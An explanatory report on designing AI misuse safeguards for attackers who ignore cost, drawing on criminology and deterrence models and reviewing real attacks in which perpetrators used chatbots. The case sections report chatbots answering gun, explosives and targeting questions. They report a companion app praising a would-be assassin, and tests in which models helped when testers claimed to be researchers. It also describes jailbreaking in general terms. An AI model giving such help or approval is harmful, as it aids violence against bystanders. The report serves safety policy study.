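# Designing AI misuse safeguards for attackers who are insensitive to cost

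## What does it mean for an attacker to be insensitive to cost?

A cost-insensitive attacker is someone whose decision to attempt misuse changes little when the cost rises, whether that cost is money, effort or the risk of punishment. Many of the safeguards that AI developers use to prevent misuse, such as writing malicious software, planning an attack or making sexual images of someone without consent, work by raising these costs. A user who meets a refusal must spend time looking for a way around it, and a user who has to prove their identity runs a greater risk of arrest. A modest extra cost can deter a fraudster, who needs to get more out of the scheme than goes in. But some people misuse AI out of grievance, ideology or curiosity, and they may accept costs that would deter any fraudster.

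There is little direct evidence on how well safeguards work against such people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a wide range of technical safeguards but finds limited evidence of how well they work across real-world uses. Criminologists and terrorism researchers have argued for decades about which offenders an obstacle or a threat will stop, and much of what follows draws on their work.

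### The main safeguards

Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, and many also add a classifier, an automated filter that judges whether a request, an answer or an account looks harmful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who uses both, with one filter reading each request and a second reading the request and the answer together. A user can get past these defences with a "jailbreak", a way of wording or disguising a request so that the system answers it anyway.

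Friction is a step that makes access slower or more demanding without forbidding it, such as a waiting period or an identity check (often called "know your customer", or KYC, after the rules for banks). A warning tells users that a request breaks the rules, or what will happen if they carry on. Monitoring means checking how people use the system, during or after a conversation, to find misuse. The response to detected misuse can be mild or severe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, contrasts blocking an answer with asking a model to rewrite it without the harmful part. A ban closes the user's account. In a referral, a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that has a human review the worst incidents before it makes a referral.

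Nearly all of this assumes that the developer runs the system. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that developers who release a model's weights struggle to stop users from removing its safeguards and cannot take the release back.

### Which costs, and who ignores them

"Cost" includes money, time, the skill an attempt requires, the risk of punishment, and shame. People weigh these very differently, but hardly anyone is indifferent to all of them. Safeguards differ in which of them they impose. A refusal adds time and perhaps requires more skill, an identity check mostly raises the risk of punishment, and a warning works largely through shame.

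A suicidal attacker ignores punishment but still wants the attack to work, and probably minds failure more than a burglar does. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) quotes the political scientist Robert Pape, who describes many terrorists as "willing to die" and therefore undeterred by fear of punishment "or of anything else". That claim is too broad because it leaves out the fear of failure.

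Believers put an extreme value on success. As Trager and Zagorcheva describe the problem, many terrorists rank their political aims so far above life and property that a small chance of success outweighs a large chance of punishment. Shame does little to deter them either, because they believe the act is right. Rage, by contrast, may last only an evening. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, allow that strong emotion can cut short offenders' usual weighing of costs, so the same person may be insensitive to cost one night and quite sensitive a few days later.

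Curious users respond to cost differently. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) studied people who attack language models to see what they can make them do. It describes the activity as non-malicious and finds that people do it out of curiosity and for fun, with some concern about the harms of releasing such models. These users may enjoy a safeguard more if it is harder to break, though they would presumably enjoy it less if the police got involved.

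In 1967 the criminologist William Chambliss separated instrumental offences, which people commit to gain something, from expressive ones, whose point is the act itself, such as venting anger or seeking excitement. He expected punishment to deter instrumental offences far better. He also separated offenders by how committed they were to crime as a way of life. In *Deterrence of Crime*, a paper from the early 1970s, Thomas and Williams kept both distinctions but redefined commitment as the offender's bond with the particular act: how emotionally tied they are to it, how they rank it against the alternatives, and how it fits into their idea of themselves. They expected committed expressive offenders to be the hardest to deter, followed by committed instrumental offenders, uncommitted expressive offenders, and finally uncommitted instrumental offenders.

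That ordering matters here because "not after money" and "expressive" are easy to confuse. A political attacker with a plan is instrumental, since the attack is a means to an end, and is also deeply committed. Thomas and Williams had no data on commitment, so they could test only expressiveness, using six serious offences with imprisonment as the penalty. Deterrence was weaker for more expressive offences in three of four datasets and almost the same in the fourth. The test was crude, and criminologists still dispute how far obstacles stop expressive crime.

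### A simple model of the decision

A little arithmetic helps to keep the motives apart. In deterrence theory, as Schaub (2009) sets it out, a threat succeeds when it makes defiance worth less to the adversary than compliance. Applied to a person thinking of misusing an AI system, the same idea says that the person makes an attempt when

pB − C − qS + I > 0

p is the chance of success, and B is the value of success to the attacker. C is the effort, including money, time and skill. q is the chance of punishment, and S is its severity, which can include shame. I is the enjoyment of the attempt itself. Doing nothing has a value of zero. The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative size matters.

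| Attacker and setting | p | B | C | q | S | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeker | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Profit-seeker, more effort | 0.5 | 100 | 35 | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | −5 |
| Aggrieved attacker, same extra effort | 0.5 | 1,000 | 35 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 465 |
| Aggrieved attacker, low chance of success | 0.05 | 1,000 | 35 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Curious user | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 30 | 17.5 |
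| Curious user, more effort | 0.5 | 5 | 35 | 0.05 | 100 | 55 | 17.5 |
| Curious user, more risk of punishment | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 100 | 30 | −2.5 |

The profit-seeker starts with a score of 20 and attacks. Raising the effort from 10 to 35 lowers the score to −5, so the profit-seeker no longer attacks. The aggrieved attacker, who values success ten times as much and does not care about punishment, still scores 465 at the higher effort. To deter this attacker through effort alone, a developer would have to raise C above 500, whereas 30 is enough for the profit-seeker. Raising the chance of punishment has no effect, because S is zero. Cutting the chance of success to 0.05 still leaves the score at 15, so the aggrieved attacker goes ahead but fails 19 times in 20.

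Extra effort does not deter the curious user, because we assume that the enjoyment rises with the difficulty. This assumption has some support from the criminologist Richard Wortley, to whom Cornish and Clarke were replying. He argued that conspicuous obstacles such as locks and screens can challenge a committed offender to try harder. A higher chance of punishment does stop the curious user, who is therefore nearly the opposite of the aggrieved attacker.

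The p and q in the formula are the attacker's own guesses. Ronald Clarke's 1983 definition of situational crime prevention, reprinted in Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*, likewise refers to risks "as perceived by a wide range of offenders". Whether an attempt succeeds depends on the true p. If an aggrieved attacker believes his chance of success is 0.5 when it is really 0.05, the formula gives a score of 465, and he goes ahead confidently but still fails 19 times in 20. So a safeguard that nobody knows about can defeat attempts without discouraging any, and a bluff can discourage attempts that would have succeeded.

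*The reasoning criminal vs. Homer Simpson* (Bouhana, 2013) raises a serious objection to models of this kind: defenders of rational choice theory in criminology absorb every awkward finding by relabelling it, counting excitement as a reward and guilt as a cost, so that no behaviour could ever count against the theory. The term I is open to the same abuse, since a large enough I will "explain" any attempt after the fact. The formula is therefore a way to keep track of rewards and costs, not evidence about how attackers think, and someone in a crisis may not be calculating at all. It is useful only where someone can estimate its terms independently, by asking people why they attack or by observing which costs change their behaviour.

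### Deterrence and denial

Bouhana's objection does not apply to the last link in the chain, because a blocked attempt fails whatever the attacker was thinking. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage that a success does. Deterrence reduces the number of attempts by making people expect a bad outcome from trying. Denial reduces the other two factors by making an attempt fail or do less damage, whether or not the person is discouraged. Among a hundred people like the aggrieved attacker in the table, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.05 deters none, but it reduces the expected number of successful attacks from fifty to five.

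Writers on military strategy use the word "denial" more narrowly. Glenn Snyder, whose terms Trager and Zagorcheva adopt, distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens something the adversary values, from deterrence by denial, which hardens a target until an attack no longer seems worth trying. Both work by persuading the adversary not to attack. Snyder used "defense" for measures that limit the damage once deterrence has failed. Safeguards against an attacker who will not be discouraged must rely mostly on defense in Snyder's sense, so "denial" has to include it here.

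*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives two reasons to check the identities of AI users. The checks deter malicious people by making access harder to get, and they let a company revoke the access of people who misuse the system and keep them from coming straight back. Deterrence works only on attackers who mind the trouble, but revoking access also stops those who do not, provided they cannot get another identity.

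Anderljung and Hazell divide interventions into three stages: restricting who can get a dangerous capability, limiting the harm once someone misuses it, and responding afterwards with penalties and remedies. They prefer to rely on the later stages where possible, because restricting capabilities hinders legitimate users most. But penalties protect future victims mainly by deterring future attackers. If those attackers don't care about penalties, society has to rely more on the earlier stages, which inconveniences ordinary users more.

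The way developers estimate risk can hide this problem. Clymer and colleagues propose a formula for the yearly risk from an AI system with safeguards:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the number of attempts expected in a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest. Comparing R with the risk if nobody had the system gives the system's uplift, which is how much using it increases people's ability to cause harm. Safeguards delay an attacker who needs a given number of requests answered. The attacker can still reach the same chance of success, but only after spending the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, so safeguards reduce risk only when people give up first.

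Suppose a plan takes eight weeks with an unguarded system and safeguards add twelve (the numbers are again invented). An attacker who gives up after ten weeks fails, but one prepared to spend a year succeeds. The result therefore depends on the far end of f(t), where the cost-insensitive attackers are, and f(t) comes from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. An estimate of f(t) that is accurate for the typical attacker could still be badly wrong about the few who matter most.

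An attacker may be willing to spend more than they have, however, since nobody has unlimited time, skill or attention. The "novice" in Clymer and colleagues' threat model is a lone wolf with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A safeguard can stop such a person by requiring more than they have, even if they think success is worth it. The aggrieved attacker in the table would spend up to 500 units of effort for an even chance of success, but if they have only 100, a safeguard that requires 120 will still stop them.

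The same limit restricts what an attacker can achieve by persisting. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, fourteen tries give a better than even chance of at least one success. At 35 units per try, fourteen tries use 490 units. An attacker with a budget of 100 units gets two tries, and about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Friction can therefore contribute to denial even against attackers it does not discourage, provided it uses up something they cannot replace.

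Trager and Zagorcheva argue that even fanatical terrorists can be deterred from some courses of action. They say terrorist groups rank their goals and choose means accordingly, so a state can deter them by threatening political aims that members value more than their lives. It can also deter financiers and other helpers, who are less committed, early in the long preparation for a major attack. But their argument is that groups are rational, which they say need not be true of every individual. An attacker working alone may have no helpers to deter and no political aims that a government, let alone an AI company, could threaten.

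### Five ways to change the setting

Situational crime prevention reduces crime by changing the setting where it happens rather than the people who commit it. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) traces it partly to rational choice theory, the view that offenders weigh reward against risk, which also underlies the formula above. Cornish and Clarke grouped its 25 techniques under five aims. *Situational crime prevention*, a teaching text from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), applies the approach to online crime, where platform moderators can do the job that guards and shop assistants do in physical settings.

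The everyday examples in the next table come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

| Aim | Everyday example | AI example | Main effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort | Steering column locks | A classifier that blocks harmful requests | Raises C, lowers p |
| More risk | Identity cards for taxi drivers | An identity check that ties an account to a named person | Raises q |
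| Less reward | Ink tags on shop goods | Detecting fake sexual images so that social media sites can block them | Lowers B |
| Less provocation | Efficient queues and polite service | A refusal that is courteous and does not lecture | Keeps anger from adding to B or I |
| Fewer excuses | "Shoplifting is stealing" signs | A warning that a request counts as misuse, and why | Adds shame to S |

The last AI example is based on a proposal in the *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (2024). If a user asks for a chatbot that answers social media posts with misinformation, the system should tell the user that this is misuse and explain why. The surveyed products gave little or no such warning.

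Cornish and Clarke did not expect the five aims to work equally well on everyone. They described three ideal types of offender. Predatory offenders have already settled any moral qualms, so only effort, risk and reward are likely to influence them. "Mundane" offenders are mostly law-abiding people who cheat on their expenses or drive home drunk. They need an excuse, so taking it away can stop them. Provoked offenders react to pressure or insult, usually because something they already care about is under threat. An ideological attacker fits none of the three exactly. Like predatory offenders, this attacker has no moral qualms left for a warning to appeal to, but may not share their fear of arrest. A curious user who has never thought of jailbreaking as misuse is closer to the mundane offender, and a one-sentence warning might be enough to stop them.

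## Who has misused AI for reasons other than money?

Few cases are documented, and nearly all came to light because someone carried out or attempted an attack. Police statements, court filings and, in one case, thousands of released chat messages show fairly well what these people asked AI systems for, but it is much harder to tell whether the answers affected what they did.

### Personal grievance

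On 1 January 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck blew up outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself just before the explosion. The blast caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, according to the Associated Press in *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). In his notes, Livelsberger called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country, but he also wrote that he needed to "cleanse" his mind of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. He bore no ill will toward Trump and wanted Americans to rally around him.

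The FBI thought the Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, and that family problems and personal grievances may have contributed, as CBS News reported in *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The public knows only part of his motive because the Department of War classified the manifesto investigators recovered from his phone, according to Fox News.

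Livelsberger sent ChatGPT at least 17 prompts within an hour about explosives and ammunition, where to buy materials, and how to buy a phone without identifying himself. The prompts that police showed to reporters were in plain English and used none of the usual jailbreaking tricks, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. He planned to die, so it is not surprising that the warnings didn't stop him.

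ChatGPT may have saved Livelsberger some searching, but the Las Vegas sheriff's description of the use of AI as a "game changer" seems too strong. Livelsberger was a Green Beret who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he presumably knew more about weapons than most chatbot users, and his bomb did little damage.

The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 is much better documented. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, of killing two people and wounding several others in and around the student union. WTXL reported in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026) that his trial is due to begin in June 2027 and that the lawyers have yet to settle questions about his mental status. No court has yet ruled on his motive, so what is known about it comes mostly from his own messages.

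One user exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT from March 2024 onwards. A Florida Phoenix article in Orlando Weekly says he consulted it almost daily about homework, haircuts, losing weight and girls. He wrote repeatedly about suicide. He called himself an "incel" (involuntarily celibate), a label used by some men who feel shut out of sex and relationships, although most of his anger was at other men. He also identified with fascists and asked at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

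According to WKMG ClickOrlando in *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), ChatGPT tried to console the suspect, explained the symptoms of depression, and suggested a counsellor and a crisis line. It also answered his questions about how much media coverage a shooting at the university would get, how certain guns worked, and when the student union was busiest. He does not seem to have disguised these questions, and he named the university, but he did not announce a plan.

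After Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, a company spokeswoman said that ChatGPT's answers were factual and widely available elsewhere, and that it did not encourage anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). In a separate civil case, OpenAI has argued that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

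Ikner probably did not need most of ChatGPT's help. Investigators say he took his stepmother's former service weapon, so he did not need a chatbot to get a gun, and a student can find out when the student union is busy by walking past it. But three minutes before the shooting began, he asked ChatGPT how to operate a gun, and it told him. That help is harder to dismiss because he apparently did not know this at that moment, though he could have looked it up elsewhere.

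### Ideology

Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed him, injured several bystanders and destroyed the clinic's building. The threat of execution cannot deter someone who believes, as he did according to the Justice Department, that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that it is better not to exist.

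Prosecutors told reporters from the Long Beach Post and other outlets that Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He did so three days before Daniel Park, who shared his views, came to stay with him for about two weeks in late January and early February. Officials did not name the program, according to CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). Their summary describes what Bartkus looked up but not how the program replied, so it is unclear whether it refused any of his requests.

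Bartkus had started long before that. ABC7's *Palm Springs police chief believes others may have known* (2025) reports that investigators found videos he had posted of homemade explosive devices, some of them six years old. Straight Arrow News's *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reports that prosecutors alleged Park began sending him materials in October 2022. That was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chat program may have improved the bomb, but Bartkus already had the intention, some practice and a supplier. He was also not very careful to hide his plans, which he alluded to in messages online. Park died in custody within weeks of his arrest, so no trial will establish what each of them contributed.

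Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had used ChatGPT over six months of preparation, according to *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. Security Management reports in *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* that he worked on both a manifesto and a plan with the chatbot, and that the attack resembled other violence by men who hate women.

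He allegedly sent the manifesto to a Finnish newspaper before the attack. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher, mentions this in the April 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The boy evidently wanted readers, and ChatGPT could help him with that. It probably made less difference to the violence, since a stabbing takes no technical knowledge. Published accounts contain little about what, if anything, ChatGPT refused to do for him.

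On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II in revenge for British troops' massacre of Indians at Amritsar in 1919, and he later pleaded guilty to treason. Chail had exchanged about five thousand messages with a companion on Replika, an app that provides artificial friends and partners. He called it Sarai and treated it as his girlfriend, according to Varga. When he told it that he was an assassin, it responded with admiration.

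Chail did not need the chatbot, Sarai, to explain how a crossbow works. If Sarai contributed anything, it was approval, which a filter for weapon instructions would not have caught. The effect of that approval is unclear because Chail was mentally ill and had his own historical grievance.

### Curiosity

For the study introduced earlier, Inie and colleagues interviewed dozens of people who attack AI systems for fun. The researchers describe people who look for a model's limits, mostly by hand, and rely heavily on one another's discoveries. They may therefore be motivated by status among fellow enthusiasts as well as by the puzzle. But the study covers only non-malicious activity, so it cannot show how often curiosity leads to crime.

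In two cases in Japan, teenagers may have misused AI at least partly for the challenge. In February 2025, police arrested three boys, aged 14 to 16, on suspicion of breaking into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company. The boys allegedly sold the phone lines they obtained. If so, the challenge was not their only motive. In December, police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés. He reportedly told them that he enjoyed finding weaknesses in systems. Police said that the suspects in both cases had used ChatGPT to work on their programs. It is unclear whether any of the four could have managed without AI.

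### Mixed and shifting motives

Labels such as aggrieved, ideological or curious do not fit these people neatly, which makes it difficult to choose a safeguard for each label. Livelsberger had a political message, but he also had a troubled conscience and family problems. Ikner's messages show loneliness, far-right ideas and an interest in being on the news, and it is hard to say which of these was his motive. Dividing offences into instrumental and expressive does not solve this problem, because a shooting meant to attract national coverage is a means to an end even if the shooter also acts out of rage.

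Motives can also change over months. In 2024 Ikner asked ChatGPT whether the Oklahoma City bombing was justified, in between questions about dating and video games. By March 2025 he was asking at length about terrorism and earlier school shootings. According to Orlando Weekly, he asked about the most recent school shooting two days before his attack, and about two hours before it he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university. He had probably already decided by then, although WKMG ClickOrlando suggests that this last question set off the plan. Anything that could have changed his mind would have had a better chance months earlier, when he was still asking why he was lonely.

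The same people worried about some risks and not others. Livelsberger did not fear a prison sentence, but he wanted a phone that nobody could trace to him and believed that people were following him, so he presumably worried that someone would stop him. Before the shooting, Ikner asked how Florida treats school shooters and whether they are in maximum security prisons. He may have feared punishment or just been curious, but his questions suggest that he was thinking about the consequences. A man suspected of starting the 2025 Palisades fire in California asked ChatGPT about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette, according to DW in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

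People who misuse AI for reasons other than money can still care about its price. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who study online extremism at the organisation Moonshot, found extremists on messaging apps trading prompts and splitting the price of ChatGPT subscriptions, DW reports. These people are committed enough to join an extremist channel but would rather not pay for a subscription alone. This doesn't show that a higher price would stop them, since they already avoid paying the full price by sharing it.

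### What the reviews of these cases conclude

Researchers began to collect such cases in 2025, when the number seemed to jump. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) described a marked rise in attackers who used AI to plan and prepare. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, gives the largest count in the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel. His organisation has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in a real plot or attack. These cases involve at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths.

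The 70 deaths occurred in attacks where the attacker had used AI, but many of those people might have died even if the attacker had not used it. Veilleux-Lepage, who reviews several of the same cases in CTC Sentinel, says it is still unclear whether AI gave the attackers abilities they would otherwise have lacked or was just another convenient research tool.

The five attackers described above fit the second description better. One was a trained soldier, and another had been making explosive devices for years. The other three used a knife, a crossbow and a family member's gun. None of them needed AI to invent a method of attack. Hadley agrees with most of the sceptics' argument that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. But he worries that small amounts of help add up. Over a long exchange, a chatbot might settle a doubt, correct a mistake, or make a lonely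 person feel that somebody takes the project seriously.

Varga goes further, arguing that a chatbot can be an environment that shapes what a person wants, while counterterrorism officials treat it only as a tool that extremists pick up. He points out that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and that extreme statements can gradually become normal over many conversations. Chail's five thousand messages are his clearest example of attachment to a chatbot, and he also draws on lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. His argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. He acknowledges that the cases do not prove a single causal pathway, and that the evidence is mainly case studies written after an attack. He has also developed a product that monitors conversations with AI, so he has an interest in concluding that they should be monitored.

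His central finding is that in nearly every case, existing counterterrorism monitoring could not detect the AI use. That may well be true, but his choice of cases almost guarantees this result, because a plot that police stop early produces no attack and is less likely to attract attention. The finding also applies only to the chats. Bartkus was publicly posting videos of explosive devices.

Other researchers have tested what attackers would get if they asked. Hadley's organisation put harmful requests to 27 models, one question at a time, and did not try again after a refusal. According to Hadley, about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. The models complied 17% of the time when the testers stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when they made the same requests but presented themselves as researchers.

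The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as users who hinted at violent plans. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their answers, according to Security Management. These results help explain why Livelsberger did not bother with a jailbreak, but they come from testers, who have nothing at stake and do not need to decide what to do after a refusal.

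### Why the cases cannot show how well safeguards work

The reviews draw on what police, courts and journalists have made public. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime prevention organisation, notes that Tech Against Terrorism's tracker consists of public cases. Hadley points out that prosecutions lag months or years behind the conduct and include only people who have been charged. Security agencies often withhold details of AI use, according to DW. Veilleux-Lepage does not claim that his cases are representative. He includes them as background in a CTC Sentinel article that is mainly about how AI might create new grievances.

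The sample leaves out the people who matter most for judging a safeguard, and making it bigger would not fix that. If someone asks a chatbot for help with an attack, is refused and drops the idea, there is usually no crime, trial or article.

For example, suppose that 1,000 people ask an AI for help with an attack, 990 give up after being refused, and half of the remaining ten attack. Now suppose that only ten people ask, none give up after being refused, and half attack. Anyone who collects cases of attacks will find five in both situations, all by determined people whom a refusal did not stop. Yet if half of those who gave up would otherwise have attacked, refusals prevented 495 attacks in the first situation and none in the second.

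The real numbers could be close to either. Nobody has published a count of people who gave up after a refusal, and to produce one, a company would have to find out what its users did after they closed the chat.

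## Do obstacles stop people who are not after money?

Collections of past attacks leave out everyone who gave up, but researchers can estimate how many people an obstacle stopped, without having to find them, by counting offences before and after it was introduced. If it stops half the people who would have gone ahead, the count falls by half. Criminologists have used such counts for decades to show that obstacles reduce theft. They disagree about whether obstacles also work on people who act out of anger, excitement or belief.

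### The dispute over expressive crime

In *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents* (2007), the criminologist Keith Hayward accepts that locks and cameras reduce shoplifting and theft from cars, and says they are often the cheapest practical response to everyday crime. He expects them to be less effective against expressive offences such as drunken assault, fire-setting, joyriding and hoax calls to the emergency services. People who commit these offences are often in no state to weigh the consequences. Hayward cites a study of alcohol, anger and violence by the criminologist Exum, who suggested that the rational choice model may explain only "cool-headed" behaviour.

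Hayward also argues that some obstacles add to the fun. He says that joyriders often treat speed cameras as a challenge, and that graffiti artists and skateboarders admit they are attracted by the signs meant to keep them out. He gives examples but doesn't count how often this happens. A camera that attracts a few joyriders could still slow thousands of other drivers.

Another of his arguments is a stronger objection to prison sentences than to locks. He draws on behavioural economists who think many young offenders live so much in the present that only the most immediate and certain punishments deter them. But few things are more immediate and certain than a locked door, and a teenager who gives no thought to next year still can't drive off in a car that won't start.

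Farrell (2010) replied in *Situational crime prevention and its discontents* that situational prevention already applies to many expressive and irrational crimes. He also argued that these crimes fit easily into a theory of choice that counts intangible rewards such as excitement. Hayward had partly made this point himself in 2007, when he pointed out that a bank robber gains status among other criminals as well as money, and called for a broader idea of rationality that includes emotion.

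Farrell was harsher about cultural criminology, Hayward's own approach, which focuses on what a crime means to the person who commits it. He concluded that it offered little or nothing useful for reducing crime. Hayward (2012), in *A response to Farrell*, rejected that verdict but said he did not intend an outright critique of situational prevention. By then the two seem to have disagreed less about whether obstacles work than about whose theory helps to explain crime.

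Bouhana takes a position between them. She accepts that situational prevention has worked against a wide range of crimes and that the rational choice model has helped people design obstacles, but she rejects the model as an account of how offenders think. In her view, an opportunity does not cause a crime by itself, because the offender has to notice it and see it as one. Situational prevention can therefore work even if the model is wrong about how offenders reason.

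The founders of the rational choice approach might not have minded this much. Tilley (2014), reviewing the reissue of Cornish and Clarke's 1986 collection *The Reasoning Criminal*, says that they saw rational choice as a good enough guide for policy and not as a full theory.

Evidence can show whether a particular obstacle reduces a particular offence, even though it cannot settle whether excitement is "really" a reward. Farrell and Hayward could each describe the same figures in their own terms. For example, the criminologist Marcus Felson proposed reducing drunken violence by serving drinks in smaller glasses and making soft drinks cheaper. Hayward replied that policymakers should instead ask what in the culture has linked so much violence to alcohol. That may be a good question, but researchers could find out whether smaller glasses reduce assaults without answering it.

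### Suicide and the gas supply

The best-known test concerns suicide. Suicidal people are not attackers, but punishment does not deter them, just as it does not deter attackers who expect to die. Few people have a stronger motive. If obstacles worked only on people with weak motives, they should not prevent suicides.

Until the 1960s, the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed it for reasons unrelated to suicide. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, a drop of 35%, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

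These figures give a rough estimate of how many people switched methods. Forty per cent of 5,714 is about 2,290 deaths from gas, which leaves about 3,430 from other methods. By 1975 nearly all of the 3,693 deaths were from other methods, which is about 260 more than before. So for every nine fewer deaths from gas, there was about one more from another method. This assumes that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. If they would have risen, as the trend elsewhere in Europe suggests, even fewer people switched.

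The timing supports the simple explanation. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell, and argued that neither better psychiatric care nor voluntary organisations could have produced this pattern. But he also found that suicides by other methods rose, sharply in some groups. Scotland and the Netherlands also made their gas less toxic, yet their overall suicide rates rose over the period. A general rise in suicide could have hidden the benefit there, or more people could have switched to other methods.

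Later evidence is similarly mixed. Catalytic converters made car exhaust much less poisonous in the 1990s. *Changes in rates of suicide by car exhaust asphyxiation* reports that exhaust suicides in England and Wales fell in all age and gender groups between 1987 and 1998, and that the total suicide rate also fell. Among young people, however, the total rate did not change, because suicides by hanging increased. Removing a method seems to save lives when people find the alternatives unacceptable or hard to reach, which varies between groups.

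Obstacles that block only part of a danger may achieve nothing. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* compares four bridges where the authorities did this. Suicides fell by 63% on one bridge and 74% on another, but did not change significantly on the other two. The results for those two are compatible with a modest benefit or some harm. Two of the four bridges had only 24 suicides each during the study, but the bridge with the most, 238, was one of those without a significant change.

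To prevent suicides on a road bridge in South Korea, the operators installed a system that detected unusually slow cars and alerted a rescue team. *Effectiveness of surveillance technology for the prevention of suicides in public spaces* reports that rescuers then stepped in more than twice as often, but deaths did not fall significantly. About two years after installing the system, the operators added a higher railing with spinning bars. *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge* reports that deaths then fell from 3.3 to 0.9 a year. Fewer people at risk came to the bridge, although this does not show whether they went somewhere else.

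### Airport screening and hijackers

Hijackings allow a more direct comparison of motives. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, collected records of 1,101 attempts around the world between 1931 and 2003 and analysed 826 of them from before 1986. They classed a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands. The other hijackers included people who wanted a ransom, political asylum or a free trip to Cuba.

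In early 1973, American airports installed metal detectors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required police officers at every passenger checkpoint, and the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back. Because these measures all came within about a month, Dugan and colleagues could not separate the effect of the obstacles from that of the penalties. They estimated how the measures together changed the "hazard", roughly the rate of new hijacking attempts, after allowing for the year, the type of flight and the success of recent hijackings.

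Their model gives a coefficient for each group, and raising e to the power of that coefficient gives the factor by which the rate changed. The coefficients were −0.996 for non-terrorist hijackings and −0.644 for terrorist ones, with standard errors of 0.184 and 0.410. Converted into percentages, they look like this:

| Hijackings | Number | Change in rate after early 1973 | 95% confidence interval |
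|---|---|---|---|
| Non-terrorist | 700 | 63% lower | 47% to 74% lower |
| Terrorist | 123 | 47% lower | 76% lower to 17% higher |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced ordinary hijackings, but their further conclusion that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings is too strong. The best estimate is that terrorist hijackings fell by almost half, and the drop just missed statistical significance because there were so few cases. A fall of 49% would have been significant. The difference in response between the two groups could also easily be due to chance (z = 0.78), and Dugan and colleagues call it only weak support for the idea that terrorists respond less.

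The study was also a poor test of American checkpoints against terrorists, because only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States. Other countries introduced metal detectors later and at different times, so the study's single date of February 1973 does not fit them. The data are compatible with screening having a large effect on terrorists or no effect, though terrorists may well have cared less about it than other hijackers did.

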